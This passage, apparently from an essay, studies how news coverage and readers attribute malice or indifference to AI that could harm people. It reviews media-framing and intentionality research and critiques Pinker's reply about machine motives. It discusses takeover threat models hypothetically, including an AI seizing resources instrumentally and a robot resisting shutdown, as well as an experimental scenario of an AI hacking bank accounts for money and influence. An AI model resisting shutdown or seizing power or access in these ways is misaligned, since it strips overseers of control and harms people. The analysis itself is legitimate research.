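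Hand counts of articles from before ChatGPT's release also found few such stories. For *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), three trained coders read 208 articles mainly about AI, published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. More than half mentioned AI's shortcomings, but only 9% mentioned an "unforeseen risk, or run-away train", and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The word "superintelligence" almost never appeared, and writers who used it tended to be criticizing it. One of the exceptions was a Washington Post columnist's worry that "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern", which describes a loss of control but not a motive.

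Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, examined 399 articles that five newspapers published between January 2009 and September 2018. The main topic was business in 143 articles and threats in 34. Coders also rated, on a three-point scale, how specifically each article discussed a risk. Misuse and job losses received fairly high ratings for specificity, while threats to human existence and "runaway train" risks received low ones.

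The low ratings matter more here than the small number of articles. Steps 2 to 4 of the indifference argument explain why a machine with no ill will would do harm, and a writer who mentions the danger without specifics has probably left those steps out. But the rating doesn't measure whether the writer replaced them with something else.

### Whether AI news is too gloomy

The online magazine Freethink complains in *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that the public is getting "the science-fiction version of the AI story", in which AI either saves everyone or kills everyone. The article quotes Nick Diakopoulos on the "Hollywood-ification" of public understanding. Diakopoulos is also one of the three researchers who found existential risks in 7.24% of articles that reported harm.

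*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviews early studies of tone and concludes that most found AI coverage positive overall. Fast and Horvitz studied 30 years of the New York Times and found that discussion of AI was much more optimistic after 2010, though concern about AI's negative effects grew. Garvey and Maskal (2020) used sentiment analysis, in which software scores the emotional tone of a text, and found no negative bias in New York Times coverage from 1956 to 2018 or in three months of wider news from 2017 and 2018. Nguyen and Hekman, however, used word lists to score 3,098 articles from four American and British outlets and found that the tone gradually became more negative during the 2010s.

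The choice of sources explains part of the positive tone of AI news. Vicsek and colleagues found that benefits outweighed drawbacks in 46% of the articles they studied, and drawbacks outweighed benefits in 37%. Benefits outweighed drawbacks in 71% of articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, and in 12% of those that cited nobody with a stake. That share also differed by newspaper, at 58% for the Wall Street Journal and 29% for the Washington Post.

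News articles linked AI with danger more often after ChatGPT's release. Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before the release and the six months after. They used software to find sentences about AI that contained a word or phrase related to danger, such as one for a warning or a weapon. The share of articles with at least one such sentence rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two coders then read 200 of these sentences from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%.

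Much of this increase came from practical worries such as fraud and abuse. But the share of sentences that mentioned a very broad or unspecified threat from AI also roughly doubled, to 28% by one coder's count and 30.5% by the other's. Readers can most easily infer malice from these sentences, because they mention a danger without explaining its cause.

*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared the tone of 8,924 articles about AI with that of 4,000 articles about other subjects, from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. It estimated that a North American article about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative, which was higher than the 13 to 15% for AI articles in the other regions but lower than the 40.8% for North American articles about other subjects.

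Piper and Pearman also had two language models state the moral of each AI story. North American stories were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral than stories from elsewhere. Adjusting for the difference in tone reduced the gap to 5.0 points. Most of the extra caution is therefore associated with a general habit of negative reporting, though the study cannot prove that the habit causes it.

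Freethink's complaint may still describe what readers experience. In the sample from Ryazanov and colleagues, both before and after ChatGPT's release, about 1.9% of articles mentioned artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Because coverage grew so fast, the number of these articles rose from 15 in the first six months to 100 in the next six. A reader could have seen such articles nearly seven times as often without any change in journalists' priorities. Counts of risks also don't show whether reporters pass on predictions of extinction uncritically, since an article that debunks a prediction mentions it too.

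The tone of a text is a poor guide to the motive it attributes to an AI. A careful account of how an indifferent AI would kill everyone is very negative, while a cheerful review of a film about an evil robot might score as positive. A simple word list would count "hate" as negative even in Yudkowsky's line that the AI does not hate you.

### Close readings and interviews

Researchers who read fewer articles more closely can examine how journalists explain a danger. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that journalists treated AI's impact as unavoidable and its direction as uncertain. The power struggles in these stories were between governments, companies, experts and citizens,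 and AI was not a participant. All three newspapers compared AI to nuclear weapons or the effects of climate change, which have no intentions of their own.

Magalhães still faults the journalists. He argues that by presenting AI as inevitable, they served the interests of the big technology companies and gave too little space to people who oppose how those companies are introducing it. Freethink makes nearly the opposite complaint, and both could be true of different articles.

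In a thesis hosted by the London School of Economics, Horvathova analysed how UK news media portray AI as an existential risk and how that portrayal overlaps with science fiction. The thesis treats the media as builders of technological myths and uses critical discourse analysis, a close reading of the interests and assumptions a text serves. This method could identify where an article replaces indifference with malice, but the thesis covers only a selection of articles, so it cannot show how often that happens.

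The malice framing may not originate with journalists. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combined a computer analysis of 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.4 million tweets with 57 interviews of people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. One interviewee, called Raymond in the paper, mocked the plan to build something smarter and more powerful than people: "And let's enslave it. That's going to work out well." He was predicting a slave revolt, which is close to the resentful robots that Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues had dismissed as science fiction in 2010. A reporter who quoted him accurately would have published something very like a malice framing.

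Other interviewees rejected the idea of malicious AI but did not describe AI as indifferent. Paul, who had sat on an AI ethics committee, attributed harm to misuse. He said that an AI cannot be "an agent of evil" when it does as it was told, and that the bad guy is whoever gave the order. Ryan, a researcher at a leading AI company, thought that current systems probably have no overarching goal, which contradicts step 1. The researchers recruited volunteers through LinkedIn events, so the interviews show the range of opinion in the field but not how common each view is.

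Anthis and colleagues also suggest how a warning might lose its point as it spreads. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" can shrink to "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors. They offer this as a plausible mechanism but did not test it. As in the news stories that left step 4 out of Hawking's answers, the argument fails because part of it is omitted, even if nothing hostile is added.

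### Categories that come close to motive

A few researchers have used categories that seem to record what the machine wants. The closest is in the study by Ryazanov and colleagues, where two coders also read 390 sentences in which AI took a human-like role, such as thinking or speaking. They put between 2 and 21 sentences, or roughly 1 to 11% of each sample, in a sub-group for AI presented as having emotions, depending on the coder and the period. The wide range shows how hard the judgement is. The sub-group would also include a chatbot that professes affection as well as one that professes hatred. Across all the human-like categories, the coders agreed on only 65% of the earlier sentences and 59.5% of the later ones. The researchers attributed this to the coders' training, because one came from computer science and was more likely to read a phrase like "machine learning" as a technical term.

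"Killer robots" usually means weapons, though it sounds like a category for malice. Anthis and colleagues used software to group words from Twitter by the contexts in which they appear, and gave that label to a group whose closest words included "putin" and "pentagon". A soldier or a government directs such a weapon, so the label belongs mostly to misuse. Their "Existential Risk" group includes "take_over", "destroy" and "wipe_out", which could all describe an indifferent machine as well as a hateful one. *Contending Frames*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a search for a "Killer Robots" frame in a collection of 7.9 million American news articles from 2012 to 2020. A count of that frame is ambiguous in the same way unless someone reads the articles.

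Other labels describe a relationship between people and AI. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) identifies "AI versus human" as one of six narratives in English and Spanish news. Two sides can be opposed without either hating the other, as step 4 requires. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), by researchers at the University of Málaga, introduces an index of "AI anxiety" for European and American headlines, based on how far they present AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of humans. The index would not distinguish an indifferent superintelligence from a malicious one, because both would have all three properties.

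The morals that Piper and Pearman extracted include motives. "Greed" and "exploitation" were among the keywords most typical of North American AI stories. But the researchers did not record whether the greedy party was a company, a criminal or the AI itself.

*Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse* (2025) offers a way to fill that gap. Its method labels the parties in an article as hero, villain or victim, so applying it to AI news would separate stories in which the AI is the villain from those in which a company is. Researchers would still need to add a question about why the villain does harm.

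| Study | Articles | Period | What the researchers coded | Category nearest to motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuan and colleagues | 399 | 2009–2018 | Topic, tone, risks and benefits | Threat; "run-away-train" |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 | 2021–2022 | Costs, benefits, hype and sources | "Unforeseen risk, or run-away train" |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 | 2022–2023 | Danger and human-like wording | AI with emotions |
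| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 | 2022–2024 | Type of negative effect | Existential risks |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 12,385 | 2022–2024 | Type of negative effect | AI system safety, failures & limitations |
| Piper and Pearman | 8,924 on AI | 2022–2024 | Moral of the story and tone | Keywords such as "greed" |
| Anthis and colleagues | 371,312 | 2018–2024 | Groups of related words | "X-risk Campaigns" |

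### A coding scheme for the missing question

A coding scheme based on the five steps of the indifference argument could measure the change directly. Coders would examine passages, from a headline to a few sentences long, that describe an AI system seriously harming people. They would exclude passages in which a person uses AI to do the harm or a system merely breaks down, then answer four questions about each remaining passage.

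1. Which of the five steps does the passage contain?
2. Is the harm a side effect, a means to something else, or a goal in itself? Coders can also answer "unclear".
3. What motive does the passage give the AI: indifference, ill will, power for its own sake, or none? Ill will and power for its own sake both count as malice framing.
4. Whose words are they: an expert's, a reporter's, a headline writer's or a critic's?

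Here are two invented sentences to try it on.

Sentence A: "A system built to keep a data centre running might cut off a city's electricity, because its goal doesn't depend on the people who live there."

Sentence B: "One day the machines will tire of taking orders and make us pay for it."

| Question | Sentence A | Sentence B |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1: it pursues an outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Step 2: its makers cannot reliably set its goals | No | No |
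| Step 3: its goals give people no weight | Yes | No; it wants them to suffer |
| Step 4: it needs resources or freedom from interference | Yes, electricity | No |
| Step 5: it is able to prevail | Implied | Implied |
| Kind of harm | Side effect | Goal in itself |
| Motive | Indifference | Ill will |

Real sentences are often harder to code. "An AI could decide to wipe out humanity" describes a deliberate act but gives no reason for it, so its motive should be coded as "none". Coding it as ill will would inflate the count of malicious portrayals, because an indifferent AI might also kill on purpose. "Power-hungry AI" could refer to a craving for control, the pursuit of control as a means to something else, or high electricity use, and coders would need the surrounding text to tell which. They would also have to code what a passage asserts, not the vocabulary it uses.

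To measure a change, coders need the original statement as well as the retelling. Let N be the number of pairs in which the original gives the AI no malicious motive, and M the number of those in which the retelling does. Then

Rate of change to malice = M / N.

Coders would separately count pairs in which the original explains that the AI is indifferent and the retelling gives no motive. Of the eight outlets in the earlier table on Hawking's Reddit session, seven described a danger from AI itself, and at most one of those, The A.V. Club, changed the motive to malice. A fair sample would need many originals that, unlike Hawking's, don't explicitly rule out malice.

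The coders would also have to agree with each other, and a plain percentage can hide disagreement about a rare category. Suppose two people each read 200 passages and each marks 10 as malicious, but only five of the passages are the same. They agree on 190 of the 200, or 95%. By chance alone they would agree on 90.5%, because both leave most passages unmarked. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

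kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47.

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vicsek and colleagues generally got above 0.80 on a similar measure, but their coders judged things like whether an article mentions a benefit.

Small samples are also almost useless because so few articles discuss existential risk. If 7.24% of articles about AI's harms mention it, a sample of 208 such articles would include about 15 that do. Even if none of the 15 had a malice framing, the true share of existential-risk articles with one could still be as high as 18%, with 95% confidence. Researchers would do better to search a large collection with software for passages about AI harming people, as Ryazanov and colleagues did for danger, and then have people code several hundred of them.

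Language models could do some of the coding, as one did in both studies by Allaham and colleagues. The results would need checking by hand, because when Piper and Pearman had two models extract moral keywords from the same articles, their rankings showed only low to moderate agreement. Metaphors such as slaves, masters and monsters imply a motive without stating one. To classify them, coders might use the standard set of categories that Stone (2026) proposes in *Narrative Frames* for metaphors in AI policy debates.

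## Why readers infer ill will from harm

Readers can add a motive that a news article never mentions, so counting the motives in articles shows only what journalists write. Psychologists have found that people readily infer intentions from harm. Their best-known experiment on this is about a man whose attitude is very close to that of the machine in the indifference argument.

### The chairman who didn't care

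In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories about a company chairman. In one, a vice-president tells him that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. "I don't care at all about harming the environment," he answers, and adds that he just wants as much profit as he can get. The company starts the program and the environment suffers. The other story has "help" in place of "harm". Of the people who read about harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about help said he had helped it intentionally.

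Knobe then tried a military story on another 42 people. A lieutenant orders a squad up a hill, saying that he only wants the hill and doesn't care what happens to the soldiers. When the order moved the soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he had done this intentionally, compared with 30% when it moved them out of the line of fire. Across both experiments, people gave the agent a lot of blame for the harm (4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6) and little praise for the help (1.4).

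This asymmetry is called the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect. People call a foreseen harmful side effect intentional far more often than a helpful one. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the chairman gives the environment a weight of zero. He ranks plans by profit alone and approves the program for the same reason in both stories. Most people still said he did the harm on purpose, even though his attitude is the same indifference that proponents of the indifference argument attribute to AI.

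The result has held up well. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the chairman experiment with 7,982 people, who rated how intentional the side effect was from 1 to 7. The average was 5.34 for harm and 2.17 for help, a gap of 1.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.45 in Knobe's study. Most earlier studies had sampled whoever was easy to reach, so *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) surveyed 2,295 people drawn at random from the German population. Of these, 90.5% called the harm intentional, and 92.5% said the help was not. The size of the effect varied with gender, migration background and whether people were managers, but not with personality. At least one replication has failed to find the effect. It is reported in the Persian-language paper *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* ("Measuring the Replicability of the Knobe Effect"), which used an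 Iranian sample and a variety of scenarios.

The chairman is still an imperfect stand-in for an indifferent AI. Lymer and Blomberg point out in *Experimental philosophy, ethnomethodology, and intentional action* that the stories differ significantly from Knobe's abstract summary of them. In the summary, the chairman foresees a side effect and doesn't care about it. In the harm story, a colleague raises the damage as a drawback and the chairman brushes it aside, which a reader could easily take for contempt. In the indifference argument, nobody warns the AI, and it makes no callous reply.

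### Why people say "intentionally"

Researchers disagree about what causes the effect. The disagreement that matters for AI risk is whether people who call a harm intentional are also attributing additional mental states to the agent.

Knobe suggested that people call a harm intentional because they regard it as bad, so moral judgement helps decide when the word "intentionally" applies. Someone who says that an AI would "intentionally" kill people might therefore believe only the indifference argument's claim that the AI would foresee the deaths, go ahead, and be doing something terrible.

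The philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggest a rival explanation, that people say "intentionally" because denying it would sound like excusing the chairman. If so, the effect should disappear once people can condemn him in some other way. In 2021, Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood seemed to have made it disappear. Their participants tended to accept a sentence saying that the chairman didn't harm the environment intentionally, but did so knowingly and deserved blame.

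Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, suspected that people had accepted the whole sentence for the sake of its second half. They asked 67 people to rank four statements, which covered every combination of intentional or not and responsible or not. People could now condemn the chairman without calling the harm intentional, yet 52% ranked first the statement that he was responsible and had acted intentionally, and only 21% the statement that he was responsible but had not acted intentionally. In a second study, 250 people saw either one statement or all four. Their ratings barely differed, although the pressure to condemn him should have been much greater with only one. This is fairly strong evidence that people mean it when they say the chairman acted intentionally.

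Adams and Steadman have also argued that people read further attitudes into the chairman, and this possibility matters most for the malice framing. The review *Moral judgment as information processing* describes studies in which people were more likely to say the chairman knew about the outcome, decided to bring it about and favoured it when he caused harm than when he helped. People who think he favoured the harm no longer see him as indifferent. In the worked example, they have set w below zero. However, the studies compare the two chairmen, so they don't show that most people thought he welcomed the damage.

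Researchers also disagree about the role of emotion. *Two Distinct Moral Mechanisms for Ascribing and Denying Intentionality* attributes the judgement about harm to emotion and the judgement about help to people's sense of what is statistically normal, while *Cold Side-Effect Effect* reports that emotion does not account for the influence of morality on these judgements. Oda, in *Is the Knobe Effect due to Error Management?*, considers whether people over-attribute intention because overlooking a deliberate harm is a serious mistake. If that is right, warnings about human extinction should produce especially strong judgements of intent, since no mistake could be more serious. Waleszczyński, Obidziński and Rejewska (2021) argue that the judgement depends on how good or bad the main effect and the side effect are relative to each other, not on the agent's attitude. On their view, telling readers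 that an AI is indifferent would do little to stop them calling the harm intentional.

### Putting a robot in the chairman's place

The most direct test with machines, *You Did That on Purpose!* (Kegel and Ghanem, 2024), compared a human, a humanoid robot, which has a roughly human form but is visibly a machine, and an android robot, which imitates a person's appearance. It found the side-effect effect for the human and the android but not for the humanoid, and concluded that the effect becomes more relevant as robots become more human-like. The explanations it tested could not account for the android result. *The Group Knobe Effect* reports the effect for groups, so it does not require an individual person.

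People probably infer ill will from harm less readily when an AI causes it than when a person does. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) summarizes research in which people judged humans to be more blameworthy, and to have acted more intentionally, than AI systems that did the same harm. A superintelligence without a body looks even less like a person than a humanoid robot does, but it plans and acts far more capably than any robot in these experiments, and nobody has separated the effect of appearance from the effect of ability.

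In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) studied the mental states behind such judgements. Their 513 participants read about Jarvis, who spreads a fertilizer to increase a farm's potato yield and pollutes the groundwater as a side effect. Across versions, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or "a robot equipped with artificial intelligence". He either knew about the pollution or didn't, and depending on the weather, the fertilizer either made many people ill or was diluted until it was harmless. No version had a helpful side effect, so the experiment could not test for the Knobe asymmetry.

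If the story stated that Jarvis knew about the pollution, people agreed that Jarvis knew, whether Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot. Stuart and Kneer suspected that people might be speaking loosely about the robot, so they also offered "knew" in quotation marks, "was aware" and "had information". People did not prefer these wordings for the robot any more than for the employee. When the pollution made people ill, they blamed the robot less than the human or the company. They even blamed a robot that knew about the pollution less when people became ill than when rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer's favoured guess is that people look for a responsible human when there are real victims.

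In an experiment much closer to misalignment, participants gave an AI more of the blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked 50 people about a user who tells an AI to make money, which it does by hacking bank accounts. The harm is a means to making the money. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and the user's at 45.

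- Autonomy counted for a great deal. If the user had ordered the hacking, blame for the AI fell to 47. People also thought it had foreseen the outcome less well (52, against 69 when it chose the method itself), although it carried out the same hack in both versions.
- People blamed a human more than an AI for the same choice. When the AI asked for money and a human decided to hack the banks, the human's blame averaged about 94. The AI that made that decision got about 74.
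- Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests lowered people's ratings of the user and left their ratings of the AI mostly unchanged.

Whether people blame artificial agents more or less than humans depends on the comparison. *The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025) notes that people generally blame artificial agents less, but often blame self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents. Driving studies also disagree with each other. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), one found that people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both members made mistakes, while another found greater blame for automated drivers in every situation it tested.

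Language models can show the side-effect effect in their own judgments. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) found no strong effect in the basic versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but fine-tuning, which is further training for particular uses, amplified it in all of them. A researcher who uses a fine-tuned model to label motives in news articles could therefore introduce this bias into the results.

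### Shapes, minds and victims

The side-effect effect depends on the agent foreseeing the harm. Three other accounts start from different cues, and not all of them predict that readers will see malice.

#### Intention as the default

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle with an opening. They asked 34 students to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, mostly people, who chased, fought and hid. The researchers told a second group to interpret the shapes as persons, and many called the large triangle aggressive or a bully. Those descriptions come closer to malice than anything in the chairman studies, although the instruction had encouraged the students to see a character. A headline that describes AI in human-like terms may have a similar effect.

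Evelyn Rosset's 2008 experiments used sentences instead of shapes. People judged whether acts that are usually accidental, such as breaking a vase, were done on purpose. Those who had to answer quickly said "on purpose" more often. Rosset concluded that people assume intention by default and need extra thought to recognize an accident. If she is right, people who skim headlines will see more intention in a story about AI than careful readers will, but her account doesn't specify what intention they will see.

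*Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* (2025) found that emotional information could make people see a robot as more intentional, both in their ratings and in automatic processing in the brain. According to the paper, people may therefore wrongly hold a robot morally responsible if they associate it with negative actions.

#### Mind perception

Hatred is a feeling, so it matters whether people think AI can feel. In a 2007 survey, the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner had people compare pairs of 13 characters, including a frog, a fetus, a robot and God, on 18 mental capacities. The answers fell along two dimensions. Science News' *Two dimensions of mind perception* describes these as "experience", which includes the capacity for hunger, pain, rage and desire, and "agency", which includes the capacity for planning, self-control and thought.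 The Harvard Crimson's *How do we know who has a mind?* reports that respondents thought God had agency but only about as much experience as a robot.

Hatred, like rage, belongs on the experience dimension, so a reader who thinks an AI plans brilliantly but feels nothing has no reason to suppose it hates anyone. People's ratings of God also suggest that they can imagine a powerful agent with little emotional life, so they should be able to imagine an indifferent superintelligence. Mind perception predicts that readers will infer malice only if something makes them credit the AI with feelings.

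Describing an AI as autonomous may be enough to make readers attribute feelings to it. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, had 254 Americans read about a fictional assistant called Corion. In one version Corion could act independently, switch itself on and change its own goals, and in the other it could do none of this. People who read about the autonomous Corion rated its capacity to feel and sense about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale. They also rated AI in general as more harmful, by about half a point on a 7-point scale. In a second experiment, 256 people read that Corion either had or lacked feelings, and those who read that it had them thought it more autonomous.

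This is a problem for anyone trying to explain the indifference argument accurately, because step 1 describes a system that pursues outcomes on its own, and that description leads people to imagine feelings. Across all their experiments, Pauketat and colleagues found that autonomy increased the sense of threat more than sentience did. But their questions about threat asked whether AI may be harmful, and someone who believes in an indifferent AI would also answer yes.

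People start out fairly sceptical that AI has a mind. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), Americans surveyed in 2023 rated the average AI 4.04 for having intentions and the average digital simulation 3.22 for having emotions, on a scale from 0 to 10. Chatbots may be changing this. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) note in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* that rapid advances have led users to attribute emotions and consciousness to these models. Joo (2024) found in *It's the AI's fault, not mine* that people also blame an AI more when they perceive more of a mind in it.

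#### Completing the moral wrong

The theory of dyadic morality holds that people understand a wrong as a pair: an agent who acts intentionally and a victim who suffers. When they can see only the suffering, they infer the intention. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) writes this as

A(inferred) = g(valence(S), A),

where A is the agent's actual intention, S is what happens to the victim, and valence records whether that is good or bad. The chairman's A is the same in both stories, so the difference in people's answers must come from the valence of S. The paper accordingly treats the Knobe effect as evidence for the theory.

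The theory also predicts who will get which role. Gray and Wegner ran an experiment with two scenarios. In one, a man knocks over a tray of glasses and hurts a baby; in the other, the baby knocks it over and hurts the man. When Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with 8,002 people, participants held the man more responsible (5.41 against 3.77 for the baby, on a scale from 1 to 7) and thought he had acted more intentionally (3.62 against 2.73). They thought the baby felt more pain. If people tend to see capable beings as agents and helpless ones as victims, then the more capable a superintelligence is, the more intentional its actions toward humanity should seem. But the man's score for intention was below the scale's midpoint of 4, so on average people did not think he had hurt the baby on purpose.

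Some studies of robots conflict with this theory, which predicts that people see more intention in whatever caused a harm when there are victims. Stuart and Kneer found that participants blamed a robot less when people fell ill. Swiderska and Kuester, in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents*, found that people attributed less mind to harmful robots than to benevolent ones. This fits research on dehumanization better than it fits the idea that doing harm makes a robot seem more like an agent. Perhaps victims do lead people to infer intention, but in a human rather than in the robot. A story about AI gives readers such a human if it mentions a reckless company, but not if it mentions only the AI.

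| Account | Cue in the text | What the reader adds | Evidence on artificial agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-effect effect | A harm the agent foresees | "On purpose" | Present for an android, absent for a humanoid robot |
| Intention by default | Action verbs, read quickly | A purpose, sometimes a character | Emotional information makes robots seem more intentional |
| Mind perception | Signs of autonomy or feeling | Feelings, which hatred requires | Autonomy raises perceived sentience |
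| Moral completion | Suffering victims | A responsible agent, possibly human | Less blame for a robot that did harm; less mind for harmful robots |

### From "on purpose" to "out of hatred"

Readers who conclude that an AI would kill people on purpose are right about instrumental harm, though such harm requires no ill will, as the hired killer shows. The side-effect effect can mislead them only about side-effect harm, such as lethal waste heat from an AI's machinery, and even then it is debatable whether they are wrong. *The Dual Process model* (2025) calls the usual answer about the chairman intuitive but not logical, because he did not intend the harm. But if Knobe is right about the ordinary meaning of "intentionally", that answer is correct.

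Testing whether people infer ill will requires asking them what the agent wanted. Stuart and Kneer asked how far people agreed that Jarvis "wanted to pollute the groundwater". Agreement was higher when he knew about the pollution, so people do infer desire from knowledge to some extent. But average agreement stayed below the midpoint for the human, the company and the robot. People leaned towards denying that the robot wanted to pollute the water, even though it had a human name, made "his own decisions" and polluted the water knowingly. This is the best available evidence against a simple psychological explanation of the malice framing.

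Carro and Lagnado's study is relevant to the other part of the malice framing, the lust for power. In one version, the AI works out that money would increase its influence in society and decides on its own to hack the banks. People blamed this AI no more than one that hacked the banks because a user had asked for money (average blame was about 73 or 74 for both). In the first experiment, 26% of the reasons people gave concerned intent or foresight, but the researchers did not ask whether the AI was hostile or enjoyed having power.

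The link to readers of AI-risk texts is therefore mostly inference. *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media* is closer to ordinary reading than the stories about chairmen and fertilizer. In it, 170 Americans read a short article about either platforms where AI agents talk to each other or AI applications designed around people. Those who read about the platforms saw AI as more of an existential threat, especially if they used AI heavily. The experiment measured perceived threat and anxiety, and experiments at the University of Zurich with real AI-risk headlines measured concern about present and future harms. A reader could score high on all of these measures while believing that AI is completely indifferent.

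A better test would adapt Knobe's design. Some people would read about an AI that floods a valley to generate power and drowns the residents. Others would read that the same project happens to save the residents from drought. In both versions, the AI's goal would give the residents no weight. Readers would then say whether the AI knew what would happen to the residents, whether it acted on purpose, whether it wanted that outcome, and whether it would do the same again if it gained nothing. The side-effect effect predicts that more readers will say the AI drowned the residents on purpose than saved them on purpose. If mind perception produces the malice reading, people who credit the AI with feelings should be more likely to say it wanted the residents dead. If moral completion produces it, fewer people should say this when the story names a negligent company.

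## Critics who reply to a desire for dominance

Some prominent sceptics assume that people who warn about AI have a power-hungry machine in mind, and they argue against that idea. The best known is Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, who has argued since at least 2015 that fear of an AI takeover rests on a mistake about what intelligent machines would want. Proponents of the indifference argument accept most of his premises, so this reply doesn't address their argument. But Pinker also has objections that don't concern motives, and these are harder to answer.

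### Pinker's argument about motives

Pinker gave a short version of the argument, with four premises and a conclusion, in *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Edge's collection of brief essays by scientists and other writers.

1. Intelligence is the ability to find new means of attaining a goal.
2. The goal comes from outside the intelligence. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," Pinker wrote.
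3. People's urge to dominate comes from natural selection. Despots and serial killers owe theirs to "testosterone-sensitive circuits in a certain species of primate".
4. A machine that people design has no such history, so it can be intelligent without having the urge.
5. Anyone who expects intelligent machines to seize power is therefore projecting human psychology onto them.

Pinker found it telling that "techno-prophets" ignore the possibility that AI could develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes a passage that calls the psychology projected onto AI "parochial alpha-male". Pinker could imagine a malevolent human building and releasing a battalion of robots, but that would be misuse. The introduction to his later essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes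 the mathematician Norbert Wiener as saying that the danger comes from "what man makes of" the machine.

Pinker repeated the argument in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018) and added several others. Popular Science ran an extract as *We're told to fear robots*, with a headline about why people think robots will "turn on us" and a line below it describing the robot uprising as a myth. Readers who stopped there would have seen only the argument about motives.

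### Why the conclusion doesn't follow

Premises 1 and 2 are nearly the same as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Pinker infers that an intelligent machine need not want power over people, and Bostrom infers that it need not value them. The two inferences are compatible, and a machine that neither wants power over people nor values them is indifferent to them.

Premises 3 and 4 are common ground as well. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues had dismissed the resentful robot five years before Pinker's essay.

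Pinker's conclusion depends on an unstated premise, that a machine would seize power only if it wanted power for its own sake. Under instrumental convergence, a machine could also seize power as a means to another goal. Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown even though it has no testosterone and no interest in ruling anyone. In the worked example, Pinker's premises give no reason to expect w, the weight a system gives to people, to be either negative or positive, and at w = 0 the system picks the harmful plan B.

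The premises imply that AI would lack the urge to dominate, but they don't imply that it would care about anyone. The image of AI developing along female lines makes this easy to miss, because a person who solves problems peacefully usually cares what happens to other people, and readers will assume the same of the machine.

In a passage reposted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker calls it a fallacy to think that "intelligence implies a will to power", since the two traits merely happen to occur together in humans. But Omohundro and Bostrom argue that an AI would seek resources because it has a goal, not because it is intelligent.

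Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, made much the same argument with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in a 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They held that intelligence doesn't produce a drive to dominate, which evolved in social animals like us. Stuart Russell answered in an online debate that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't fetch the coffee otherwise. LeCun replied that people clever enough to build such a machine would not give it such a crude objective without safeguards. Here he is no longer arguing about motive but disputing step 2, the claim that makers cannot reliably set what a system pursues. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander writes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that LeCun now runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried.

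### Paperclips and testing

Pinker has also moved between the two questions, sometimes within a few lines. In June 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson hosted an exchange with him about language models, *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022). In it, Pinker complained about people who imagine a tool developing "an alpha-male lust for domination". His next sentence described what he called the standard scenario, in which an AI gets a "preposterously generic single goal" such as curing cancer and theorists fret about "the hilarious collateral damage". Collateral damage is harm done as a side effect, so Pinker had evidently met the indifference argument by then. He rejected it because he found the goal absurd.

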